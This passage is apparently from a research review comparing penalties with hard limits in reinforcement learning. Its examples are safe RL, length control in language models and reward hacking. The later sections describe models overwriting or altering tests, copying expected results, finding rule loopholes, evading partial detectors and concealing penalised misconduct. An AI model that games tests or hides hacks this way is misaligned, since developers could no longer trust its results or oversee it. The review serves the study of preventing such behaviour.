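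This experiment closely resembles a soft constraint followed by a hard one, since every violation still ended the episode after the cost signal was removed. But the reward may have encouraged violations. The arm lost reward at each step equal to its distance from the target, so ending the episode early stopped the losses. The cost for hitting a limit was that distance multiplied by the remaining time, roughly what the arm saved by stopping. Without that cost, hitting a limit could increase the arm's total reward. The results therefore show how quickly avoidance can disappear when training may reward violations, which is a harder test than simply no longer training avoidance.

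### Keeping the rule in a separate network

An older study kept the knowledge of the rule separate from the part of the agent that continued to learn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) gave agents written rules, such as a limit on how many times they could walk on lava. An interpreter network read the rule, marked the forbidden squares in view, and estimated how many violations the rule allowed. A second network used this information to choose actions.

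After training both networks, Yang and colleagues froze the interpreter and fine-tuned the policy on new tasks without the true cost penalties. These tasks had new maps, newly worded rules and different rewards. In the grid world, for example, a key that had been worth 3 was now worth −3. The two-network agents earned more reward and exceeded the limits less than agents with a single network for both jobs, which generally failed to transfer what they had learned about the rules to the new task.

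The policy still received the interpreter's marks at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy can retain avoidance by itself. It is also unclear to what extent the fine-tuning lacked a cost signal, because on the robot tasks Yang and colleagues used CPO, which needs cost estimates that the interpreter could have supplied. In a project that switches to hard constraints, a frozen interpreter would serve much the same purpose as Zabounidis and colleagues' feasibility classifiers.

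### Confining later training to a certified region

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a soft constraint, because a large enough reward can outweigh its penalty for changing important parameters. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses a hard constraint instead. The method calculates how far each parameter of a safe policy can move without making the policy unsafe on its original task. Later training can use any gradient-based algorithm, but after every update the method moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest permitted value.

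The method starts from a list of every state in which at least one action could lead directly to a violation. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action in each of those states is safe. The method certifies this by checking that the total probability of the safe actions is above a threshold. Suppose a state has two safe actions and one unsafe action. If the safe actions have a total probability above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3 and the unsafe action has a probability below 1/3, so the unsafe action can't be the most probable. With $M$ safe actions, the threshold is $M/(M+1)$, and the method applies the strictest threshold to every listed state.

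It then uses interval bound propagation to look for the largest set of parameter ranges within which the policy stays above that threshold. This technique calculates the lowest and highest outputs a network could produce when its parameters vary within given ranges. The bounds are cautious, so the method may exclude some safe policies, but every policy inside the ranges is safe in the sense defined above.

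Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds with ten random seeds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the second task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and loses 1 point for each poisoned one, and the apples are in different places in the second task. The table shows the results after training on the second task.

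| Environment and method | Listed states with a safe choice, old task | Episodes without a violation, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
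| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The first two columns show why a test of avoidance should cover more than the agent's usual route. After ordinary fine-tuning in Frozen Lake, the agent chose unsafely in only 12% of the listed states, but enough of them lay on its path to ruin nine runs in ten. In Poisoned Apple, 7% of the choices had become unsafe but no episode revealed it, though a different starting point could have.

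On these maps, the certificate did not reduce performance on the new task. When Anisimov and colleagues enlarged Frozen Lake to an 8×8 grid, SafeAdapt did modestly worse on the new task than the unrestricted methods but remained perfectly safe on the old one. However, the certificate doesn't preserve performance on the old task. In Poisoned Apple, the policy's reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 after further training with SafeAdapt.

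The guarantee covers only the old task's hazards, so the agent still has to learn to avoid any new ones. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, a certified policy that sampled from its action probabilities could still take the unsafe action almost a third of the time.

In principle, this method would limit the drift in the corridor example by keeping the shortcut from becoming the policy's first choice while people are in the corridor, even if a mask had removed every penalty. The same ranges might stop the agent from learning to use the shortcut when the corridor is empty. Designers would have to calculate the ranges before the switch, from a policy that already complies in every listed state, so the method could not be used if the penalty stage left an unsafe first choice in any of them. Listing these states also requires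 a finite set of states and actions, which rules out the drones and robot arms in most of the filter experiments unless designers divide their movements into discrete steps.

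## Language models trained to be brief and then given a token limit

Penalties and safety filters for robots often measure different things, which makes it difficult to compare the soft and hard versions of a constraint. The comparison is cleaner for answer length in language models. A language model is a policy that produces one token at a time, and both the penalty and the limit apply to the number of tokens in its answer.

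A length penalty lowers the reward for each token, or for each token beyond some threshold. A target for average length limits only the average, so individual answers can exceed it. Truncation stops the answer at a fixed number of tokens, and a model that hasn't given its final answer by then gets no reward. This strongly discourages long answers even without a length penalty. Truncation is also easy to relax in a test, because the experimenter can raise the cut-off and count how many answers run past the old one.

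### Why an average doesn't guarantee a maximum

Answers of 500, 700 and 1,800 tokens average 1,000, so they meet an average-length target of 1,000, but the third would still exceed a 1,000-token cut-off. If the average length is $B$, the share of answers that reach a length $c$ can be as high as $B/c$. With an average of 1,000 tokens, up to a quarter of the answers could reach 4,000.

Long answers are often responses to hard questions, so a cut-off can do most of its damage on those questions. For this reason, *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an average token budget, which lets a model use more tokens on an olympiad problem than on simple arithmetic.

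### The length that a fixed penalty selects

Let $a(n)$ be the probability that a model answers a question correctly after $n$ tokens of reasoning, and let $w$ be the penalty per token. The model's expected reward is $a(n) - wn$. If each extra token helps less than the one before, the best length $n^*$ satisfies

$$a'(n^*) = w.$$

The model should stop when the accuracy gained from one more token equals the penalty for it.

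Suppose $a(n) = 0.9\,(1 - e^{-n/s})$, where $s$ is larger for harder questions. The best length is $s \ln(0.9/(sw))$, and the accuracy at that length is $0.9 - sw$. If $sw$ exceeds 0.9, the best length is zero. The table compares an easy question with $s = 500$ and a hard one with $s = 2{,}000$.

| Penalty per token | Easy: tokens | Easy: accuracy | Hard: tokens | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
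| 0.0001 | 1,445 | 85% | 3,008 | 70% |
| 0.0004 | 752 | 70% | 236 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 294 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

A penalty of 0.0004 halves the reasoning on the easy question but almost eliminates it on the hard one. The penalty also removes useful reasoning whose gain per token is below $w$, though the designer may have wanted to remove only repetition.

The problem is worse when reasoning helps only once it is complete. If a solution takes 1,000 tokens and shorter reasoning doesn't help, any penalty above 0.0009 per token makes an immediate guess the better choice. A model that has learned to guess gains nothing from reasoning for a few more tokens, so lowering the penalty later may not bring the reasoning back.

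Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) also object to uniform penalties, arguing in *Not All Tokens Matter* that some tokens contribute far more to an answer than others. Their method, BINGO, scores each token's importance and always penalises the unimportant ones. For wrong answers, it encourages more of the important tokens while the model's training accuracy is rising, and starts to penalise them once accuracy levels off.

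### Adjusting the penalty to meet an average

LACONIC adjusts the penalty weight instead, as a Lagrange multiplier. It uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With a budget of $B$ tokens, an answer of length $L$ scores

$$r - \lambda \max\left\{0,\; \frac{L-B}{B}\right\},$$

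where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Updates to the multiplier $\lambda$ use the average length, so with a budget of 1,000, the three answers of 500, 700 and 1,800 tokens would leave it unchanged.

Answers within the budget incur no penalty. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead made the penalty favour shorter answers even within the budget, a small mathematics model with a 550-token budget shortened its answers to fewer than 10 tokens, and its accuracy in training fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, presumably because the multiplier fell once the answers were short.

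They also cap the multiplier at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer that training allows. This keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. They prove that the accuracy lost by penalising only the excess is then at most $B/L_{\max}$. But their main experiment uses a 2,000-token budget and a 4,000-token maximum, so the bound allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points.

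The experiments are more reassuring. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of mathematics problems. "Cut-off only" means GRPO with truncation at 4,000 tokens and no length penalty. The LACONIC models were trained with the same cut-off.

| Starting model | Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Cut-off only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
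| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | None | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | Cut-off only | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | Budget 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cut-off only | 55.0% | 2,042 |
| Qwen3-8B | Budget 1,000 | 52.2% | 1,096 |

During training, the average length settled near the budget. In the tests, which allowed 32,000 tokens, every LACONIC model exceeded its budget. The DeepScaleR model with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 1,556 on MATH, a standard test set, but 3,976 on AIME, a harder competition for school students. A model can therefore meet its average budget during training but exceed it on a different mix of questions.

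The tests effectively removed the cut-off, so they show what the models trained with only a cut-off had learned from it. The DeepSeek model learned to write less on AIME, where its average length fell from 15,218 tokens to 9,090, but it did not learn to stay within the training cut-off, which was less than half the new average.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also compared the adjusted multiplier with fixed weights, using DeepScaleR and a budget of 1,000 tokens. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 gave accuracies of 46.8%, 45.6% and 41.5%, with average lengths of 3,396, 2,897 and 1,528 tokens. The adjusted multiplier gave an accuracy 5.5 points higher than the 0.05 weight did, at a similar length. They tried no weights between 0.01 and 0.05, so a better fixed weight may exist.

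A weight of 0.05 here is only 0.00005 per excess token, which would barely affect reasoning in the example above. GRPO may amplify this penalty because it divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. When all the answers to a question are correct, this division turns even tiny length penalties into full-sized differences. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, left out the division in their experiment to avoid this problem.

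### Making truncation work

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that truncation is a good enough length penalty and that earlier attempts lost accuracy because of the training algorithm. They trained two DeepSeek models with a 4,000-token cut-off and made three changes to GRPO.

The first deals with noise. Truncation turns many answers into sudden failures, and this raised the variance of the training signal from 0.29 with a cut-off at 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with one at 4,000. DLER divides the scores by the spread across the whole batch instead of each group's own spread. On AIME, this improved accuracy by about 3 points at roughly the same length. (The paper also offers a proof that more variance means more bias, but the proof treats the average of one over the spread as growing with the spread, when it shrinks.)

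DLER also allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens. GRPO ignores updates that would change a token's probability too much. This affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Ignoring their updates led the model to explore fewer ways to solve a problem.

The remaining change in DLER is to replace questions on which all 16 sampled answers get the same score, because no answer is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from them. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40%. Without this step, the average length stayed at about 2,000 tokens even though the cut-off allowed 4,000. With it, the length first fell and then rose towards the limit as the model learned to solve harder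 questions.

The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems, again with up to 32,000 tokens allowed in testing.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 56.7% | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 69.7% | 7,747 | 2,405 |

These models stayed brief without the cut-off. On AIME, the smaller one averaged 3,551 tokens and was right 34.4% of the time. LACONIC's cut-off-only version of the same model trained on the same problems with the same cut-off but averaged 9,090 tokens and was right 25.8% of the time. The two papers differ in the amount of training and other settings, but the gap suggests that the training algorithm strongly affects whether a model keeps to a hard limit after the limit is removed.

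Liu, Dong and colleagues then combined their training changes with several softer length penalties. Some penalties gave higher accuracy and others gave shorter answers, but none was clearly better than truncation at both. DLER lowered the AIME score of a stronger model with 8 billion parameters from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team recovered the lost accuracy by taking only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, multiplying them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model's answers were still 46% shorter than the original's.

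### A study in which truncation failed

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, conclude that a length constraint must be soft. Their method penalises length only on questions for which all eight sampled answers are correct. Answers up to the median length receive no penalty, the longest receives a 1-point penalty, and those in between receive a proportional one. After 170 training steps, the answers of the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo-7B-RL were 18.8% shorter and its accuracy was 0.3 points lower. After 385 steps, its answers were 37.5% shorter and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

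When they instead truncated answers to those questions at a target length, training became unstable. The updates grew out of control, accuracy collapsed, and the answers became longer on average, often with meaningless repetition.

DLER's cut-off stays at 4,000 tokens, so a model that learns to answer within it faces no further pressure to be brief. The compression study bases its target on the lengths of the model's recent answers, so the target falls as they get shorter. If the target was the median length, truncation would have caused about half of the correct answers to these questions to fail, however short they became.

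The training also differed. Li and colleagues kept the questions that DLER discards, sampled half as many answers per question and used three times the learning rate. They don't mention normalising scores across the batch. The limit on probability increases can't explain the different results, because it was almost the same in both studies (27% and 28%). Neither paper varies the other factors one at a time, and Li and colleagues didn't test DLER's method. Their experiment shows only that one form of truncation fails, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion.

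Their soft penalty also failed if training went on too long. The model eventually gave wrong answers without any reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that it learned to fail on purpose to avoid the length penalty. But their formula gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer at least 0, however long it is, so the model would gain nothing by failing. A more likely explanation is that questions the model always fails give no training signal, so they don't counteract the brevity it learns on easy questions. Li and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy starts to decline.

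Further training without the length penalty tests whether brevity lasts once it is no longer rewarded. MiMo-7B-RL's answers were 16% shorter after 20 steps of compression, but only 3% shorter after another 90 steps that rewarded accuracy alone. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reduction shrank from 21% to 10% over 145 steps of accuracy-only training. After a second round of compression and 280 more accuracy-only steps, it was 3%.

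The average hides a difference between easy and hard questions. The shortest answers, which were to easy questions, stayed short after the penalty ended. The longest answers stayed near the maximum length throughout. MiMo-7B-RL's answers didn't start to lengthen until 25 steps after the penalty ended, so a test during those steps would have made the brevity look more durable than it was.

### Does brevity spread to untrained cases?

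Clark and colleagues tested this with choices between two phrasings of the same meaning, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. It earned 1 point for a correct, well-formed sentence and lost $\lambda$ points per token. They used four values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1, with three random seeds for each.

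Half of the runs also included KL regularisation, a penalty on moving away from the original model's probabilities. If $\beta$ is the strength of this regularisation and the short phrasing saves $\Delta$ tokens, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{short})}{\pi(\text{long})} = \log\frac{\pi_0(\text{short})}{\pi_0(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Suppose that model uses each phrasing half the time and the short one saves one token. At the study's $\beta$ of 0.04, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 raises the short phrasing's share to 56%, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 raises it to 92%. Without regularisation, any positive $\lambda$ favours the short phrasing every time, because the extra token adds nothing to accuracy.

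In the experiment, the preference for the short phrasing ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed when models were trained without regularisation or a length penalty. With any length penalty, the unregularised models omitted the optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the two trained constructions that contain it.

The habit spread consistently to similar constructions not included in the training, such as "so (that)" and "sure (that)". Of four less similar choices, only the one between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted towards the shorter form, and only without regularisation. The penalty didn't affect the choice between "to" and "in order to" or between active and passive sentences. The original model already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies" so strongly that there was little room for change.

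Li and colleagues found much broader transfer. After compression on mathematics alone, MiMo-7B-RL's answers were 32% shorter on programming problems, 35% shorter on science questions and 22% shorter on logic puzzles. These reductions can come from dropping whole steps of reasoning, a more general habit than preferring one phrasing to another. A penalty intended for one kind of task may therefore shorten the reasoning on others, including tasks that need it.

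### Cut-offs that training did not include

A direct test would train a model with a length penalty and then impose a cut-off that was not used in training. The programming result from Li and colleagues comes close, because a soft penalty on one kind of task prepared the model for a hard limit on another. MiMo-7B-RL scored 3.7 points higher even though its answers were shorter. The researchers explain that about 18% of the answers previously cut off by the test's length limit now fit within it.

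Liu, Dong and colleagues compared their DLER models with earlier models under cut-offs of 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. One of the earlier models, Laser-DE, was trained with a softer length penalty and a target of about 4,000 tokens. The DLER models did better under both cut-offs, and their lead was larger at 4,000 tokens, the limit used in their training.

Most of DLER's lead over Laser-DE under the 4,000-token cut-off probably came from fitting more answers within it rather than from better reasoning. With 32,000 tokens allowed, the 7-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate on AIME, at 55.6% for DLER and 55.2% for Laser-DE, but DLER's answers averaged 3,230 tokens and Laser-DE's averaged 5,691. On the easier MATH set, Laser-DE's answers averaged 1,759 tokens, so the same cut-off should matter much less there. These tests used frozen models, so they can't show how Laser-DE would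 have adapted to further training under the cut-off.

A low score under a new cut-off can also be misleading. Xu and Chen (*What Does a Harness Repair?*, 2026) gave small models a tight reasoning limit without training them for it. In 7 of 12 comparisons, the models were more accurate with reasoning switched off, mainly because the limit had left many answers unfinished or unreadable. In an earlier experiment that prompted the study, a model with capped reasoning produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions.

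Accuracy under a cut-off is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If three correct answers take 500, 700 and 1,800 tokens, a cut-off at 1,000 reduces the score from 100% to 67%, although the model can solve all three questions. Reporting both factors shows whether the model can no longer solve a question or has only run out of tokens.

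## Language models penalised for gaming their tests and then trained with loopholes closed

Rules against cheating are harder to enforce than a length limit, because a computer can count tokens, but something has to recognise cheating before the rule can be applied. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. For example, a model that writes programs might alter the tests that grade its work.

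*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying models gaming their tests. The model receives a few numbers and a target, such as 2, 3 and 5 with a target of 16, and has to reach the target using each number once, as in (3 + 5) × 2. One file holds the problem and the answer, another holds the test, and the model can edit both. It earns its reward when the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the answer solves the original problem. An answer that passes the test but fails this check counts as a hack.

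Developers can impose a soft constraint by leaving a loophole in a test open and deducting points for the hacks they detect. They can also impose a hard constraint on that kind of hack by closing the loophole, for example by making the test file read-only. A model can still try to edit a read-only file, whereas it cannot attempt a masked action. The attempt gets no reward, so training may continue to discourage it.

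### The penalty needed when some hacks go unnoticed

Suppose a hack scores 3 points more than an honest answer and a detector catches 40% of hacks. A penalty of $P$ then lowers the average score of a hack by $0.4P$, so $P$ must exceed $3/0.4 = 7.5$ points for hacking to score worse than answering honestly. If the detector caught every hack, any penalty above 3 points would be enough.

False alarms raise the threshold further. If hacking gains $g$ points, and the detector flags a share $q$ of hacks and a share $f$ of honest answers, the penalty must satisfy

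$$P > \frac{g}{q - f}.$$

If the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, the penalty threshold in the example rises from 7.5 to 10. At that penalty, honest answers lose 1 point on average. If the detector flags honest answers as often as hacks, no penalty deters hacking.

The 40% may also be an average over different kinds of hack. If the detector catches 80% of one kind and none of another, a penalty of 8 easily deters the first kind, but the second still gains 3 points whatever the penalty. Training then favours the second kind, and hacking continues while the detector records none.

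In Countdown-Code, a detector monitoring only the test file would have caught all of one model's hacks and none of another's. The first model, with 7 billion parameters, hacked in 96% of its answers, always by altering the test. The second, with 3 billion, hacked in 61%, always by changing the problem to fit an expression it could compute. Earlier work on coding agents, cited by Khalifa and colleagues, found that penalising visible misconduct can also lead a model to conceal it.

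### When the detector is perfect

Every hack in Countdown-Code involves tampering with a file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect one. Khalifa and colleagues used this check to test penalties on the 7-billion-parameter model. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failure earned 0 and a hack earned $1-p$, where $p$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

Even at the largest penalty, a hack received a higher reward than a failure. If the model can solve a problem with probability $a$ and a hack always works but incurs a penalty $p$, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward only when $a > 1-p$. The model's accuracy must therefore be above 75% at the smallest penalty but only above 25% at the largest, which may be why larger penalties worked better. All three penalties kept hacking below 20%, and the model's accuracy continued to improve.

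Prompts that forbade editing the tests suppressed hacking faster but reduced the model's accuracy more. Accuracy fell to zero under the stricter prompt and settled near 40% under the milder one.

The penalties covered only file tampering, but they also reduced hacking on other programming tasks, where it took a different form, such as copying expected results from the visible tests. On a standard set called HumanEval, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest one. On a harder set, it fell from 14% to 3%. These results are encouraging, but the original model's rate on HumanEval was only 3%. The penalty may have stopped the model from learning to hack in general without teaching it to avoid hacking. The loophole stayed open throughout, so these runs did not test the effect of closing it after training with penalties.

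### Penalties that follow the model's habits

Few tasks allow such an exact detector. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to write counselling replies and another to write short stories. The reward came from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. Reward models often give higher scores for superficial habits, and nobody can list all of these habits in advance.

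Their method looks for the habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 answers along with their scores and may propose a penalty for a flaw that seems to raise the reward model's scores. A second language model then checks every new answer against the current list and deducts 0.5 points for each habit it finds. When no answer in a step shows a habit, the method drops the penalty for it.

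Training lasted 200 steps and produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The table shows some of the counselling habits.

| Habit | Step at which the penalty began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people what they have realised | 5 | Persisted at a low rate |
| Asking several questions at once | 37 | Persisted at a low rate |
| Opening with a filler phrase | 47 | Persisted at a low rate |
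| Breaking up sentences with dashes | 152 | Disappeared within a few steps |
| Promising that an exercise is no burden | 167 | Disappeared within a few steps |
| Insisting that an exercise needn't be perfect | 182 | Disappeared within a few steps |

Common habits became much less frequent but persisted, while rarer ones disappeared. One sample reply from the end of training still opens with a filler phrase and asks two questions. The model's replies contained on average fewer than two of the 20 habits, compared with more than four for a model trained on the reward model alone.

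The penalties affected only the behaviours they specified. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The share grew in the same way under the evolving penalties until one of them explicitly covered such openings.

It's unlikely that the common habits survived because the 0.5-point penalty was too small. The penalised model dropped more than two habits per reply, yet its reward-model score was only 0.08 lower, so each habit seems to have added far less than 0.5 points. The model may have made up some of the loss in other ways. The common habits could have survived because some instances went undetected, or because they are hard to separate from ordinary conversation.

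Some of the vanished habits may not be gone for good. A habit that still appears in one answer in a thousand will be absent from a batch of 512 about 60% of the time, and the method would then drop the penalty for it. The story task provides a small but direct example of a penalised habit coming back after the penalty stopped. A penalty for excessive length began at step 25, lapsed, and had to return at step 45.

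There may be more cases under other names. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, introduced between steps 25 and 177, are for explanations that nobody asked for, usually of why a technique works. The method rejects a proposed penalty that duplicates a current one, but it doesn't check for duplicates of penalties it has dropped. Either the check missed some duplicates or the habit returned after its penalty was dropped.

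Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the known habits to the original 30,000, retrained the reward model and trained a new counselling model on it. That model's scores on a separate counselling benchmark again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. This time the method discovered mostly different habits. Correcting the reward model for known hacks therefore left others available, but because the new counselling model started afresh, the experiment doesn't show what a previously penalised model would have done.

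### Patching written rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) examines what happens when developers close one loophole after another. A model reads the rules of a simulated institution and proposes plans to maximise its score under them. The researchers based 32 of the 72 simulations on real regulations and removed later amendments to see whether the model would find the gaps those amendments had closed.

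After each round of training, the system turns every successful exploit into a written patch and adds it to the rules. The model can still propose a known exploit, but a plan that violates a patch receives no reward. Another language model compared the plans with the real amendments and judged that, in ten rounds, the first model had found the gaps behind 61% of them.

The patches worked against the exploits they described, but a judge rated them only moderately effective against the wider family of exploits. When the researchers extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds, most reached their highest scores early, but new exploits kept appearing until the end. Later plans often used the same mechanism as earlier ones, changed just enough to satisfy the wording of the patch. For example, if a patch forbade claiming a bonus twice in 30 days, such a plan would claim it again on day 31.

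The researchers multiplied all the negative terms in the scoring rules by factors of up to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first exploit, but even at 20 the model found most of the historical loopholes. Much of this result is probably explained by the fact that a multiplier has no effect on a plan that incurs no losses under the scoring rules.

They also asked the model to review its own plans, and it flagged only 37% of the exploits. If every exploit were equally likely to be flagged, a penalty above 8.1 points would deter a hack worth 3 points. But the model was much better at recognising plans with obvious legal or ethical problems than plans that exploited unclear procedures, so some kinds of exploit would carry almost no risk of a penalty.

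The training encouraged the search for variants by giving a plan extra reward if it beat the best previous score. Training that rewarded ordinary compliance just as much might produce fewer variants. The matching of plans to amendments is also somewhat uncertain, because *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* gives the agreement between its judge and human reviewers as 0.55 in one place and 0.86 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

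### Hacking that stopped and came back

Hacking can fall even when the model hasn't learned to avoid it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models of about 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could overwrite the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

Many answers overwrote the tests from the first step, but most of these hacks failed because the replacement tests contained checks that the model's own code couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, the models largely stopped overwriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. The problems were too hard for them, and after about step 25 they went back to overwriting the tests, this time with tests that couldn't fail. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

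The retreat from hacking followed failure in runs that had no penalty. A developer who had introduced a penalty at step 10 might easily have credited it with the retreat. To rule out this mistake, an experiment needs a comparison run without the penalty and has to last long enough for hacking to return.

Wu and Tang then tested whether a lack of honest reward caused the return to hacking. Given easier problems, the larger model kept solving them honestly, while the smaller one, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, and hacking returned sooner as they lowered the limit from 50 to 10. The penalties in Countdown-Code likewise depend on honest work succeeding often enough to compete with a hack.

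Hacking in Countdown-Code could also become common after being very rare. Khalifa and colleagues first trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were hacks. The models then hacked at a rate close to zero, but when reinforcement learning began, with the loophole open and no penalty, two of them reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Neither had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples given to one of these models, its hacking stayed near zero and its accuracy reached about 78%.

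A raw violation rate near zero at the switch can therefore hide a tendency that later training brings out. These models had learned the hack by imitation, so a penalised model might behave differently. But a model that tried hacks during the penalty stage has also had the chance to learn how they work.

### Reopening a closed loophole

Wu and Tang come closest to testing how models behave with enforcement switched off. They trained some models with editable tests and others with locked tests, then measured hacking in all of them with the tests editable. They measured honest success separately, with the tests locked.

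| Training | Hacks, 4B model | Solved, 4B model | Hacks, 3B model | Solved, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Open, penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Open, internal signal | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Closed, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Closed, penalty from a judge | 2.9% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

The judge is another language model that flags answers that appear to exploit the test. Penalising those answers removed most of the hacking, but closing the loopholes in the tests worked much better, even after the loopholes were reopened. Using both together made no consistent difference.

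The "internal signal" is Wu and Tang's own method. They compared a model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference to measure how shortcut-like each answer was. If an answer scores $z$ standard deviations above its group's average, the method multiplies its reward by $1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0.5 at $z=0$ towards 1.

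When they raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2, the larger model's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9%. The threshold for a sufficient penalty can explain the sudden drop. At $\alpha = 1$, a successful hack with $z = 1$ still earns 0.94 of its 3.5 points, more than the 0.5 for honest code that fails the tests. At $\alpha = 2$, it earns −1.6. Hacks that score below their group's average still escape the penalty completely. (The paper describes taking the measurement at the end of the prompt, where it would be the same for every answer to a question and the method would do nothing. The measurements presumably came from the answers.)

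The result for closed tests is also limited because these models had no penalty stage and no hack had ever succeeded during their training. A model that had already learned a successful hack might keep it for longer. It is also unclear how much the closed training changed the models' behaviour. Attempts to overwrite the tests were common early in the open runs, but most failed. If the hacking rate counts only successful hacks, it might already have been low before training.

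To repair an environment, Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping tests read-only, watching for changes to files and removing hacks from example solutions. Wu and Tang accept that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their own method. A repaired environment could also record blocked attempts to edit the tests. Developers could then calculate a raw violation rate for this kind of hack without reopening the loophole, but they would miss hacks that don't change the tests.

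Even a test with the loophole open can mislead if it uses only one prompt. In another Countdown-Code experiment, Khalifa and colleagues told the model during training to exploit the loophole, then removed that instruction for testing. Hacking almost disappeared, although the model had practised it throughout training. Learned avoidance could depend on the prompt in the same way. A model trained with a warning against editing the tests might behave well only when the prompt includes that warning, so researchers should also evaluate it without the warning.
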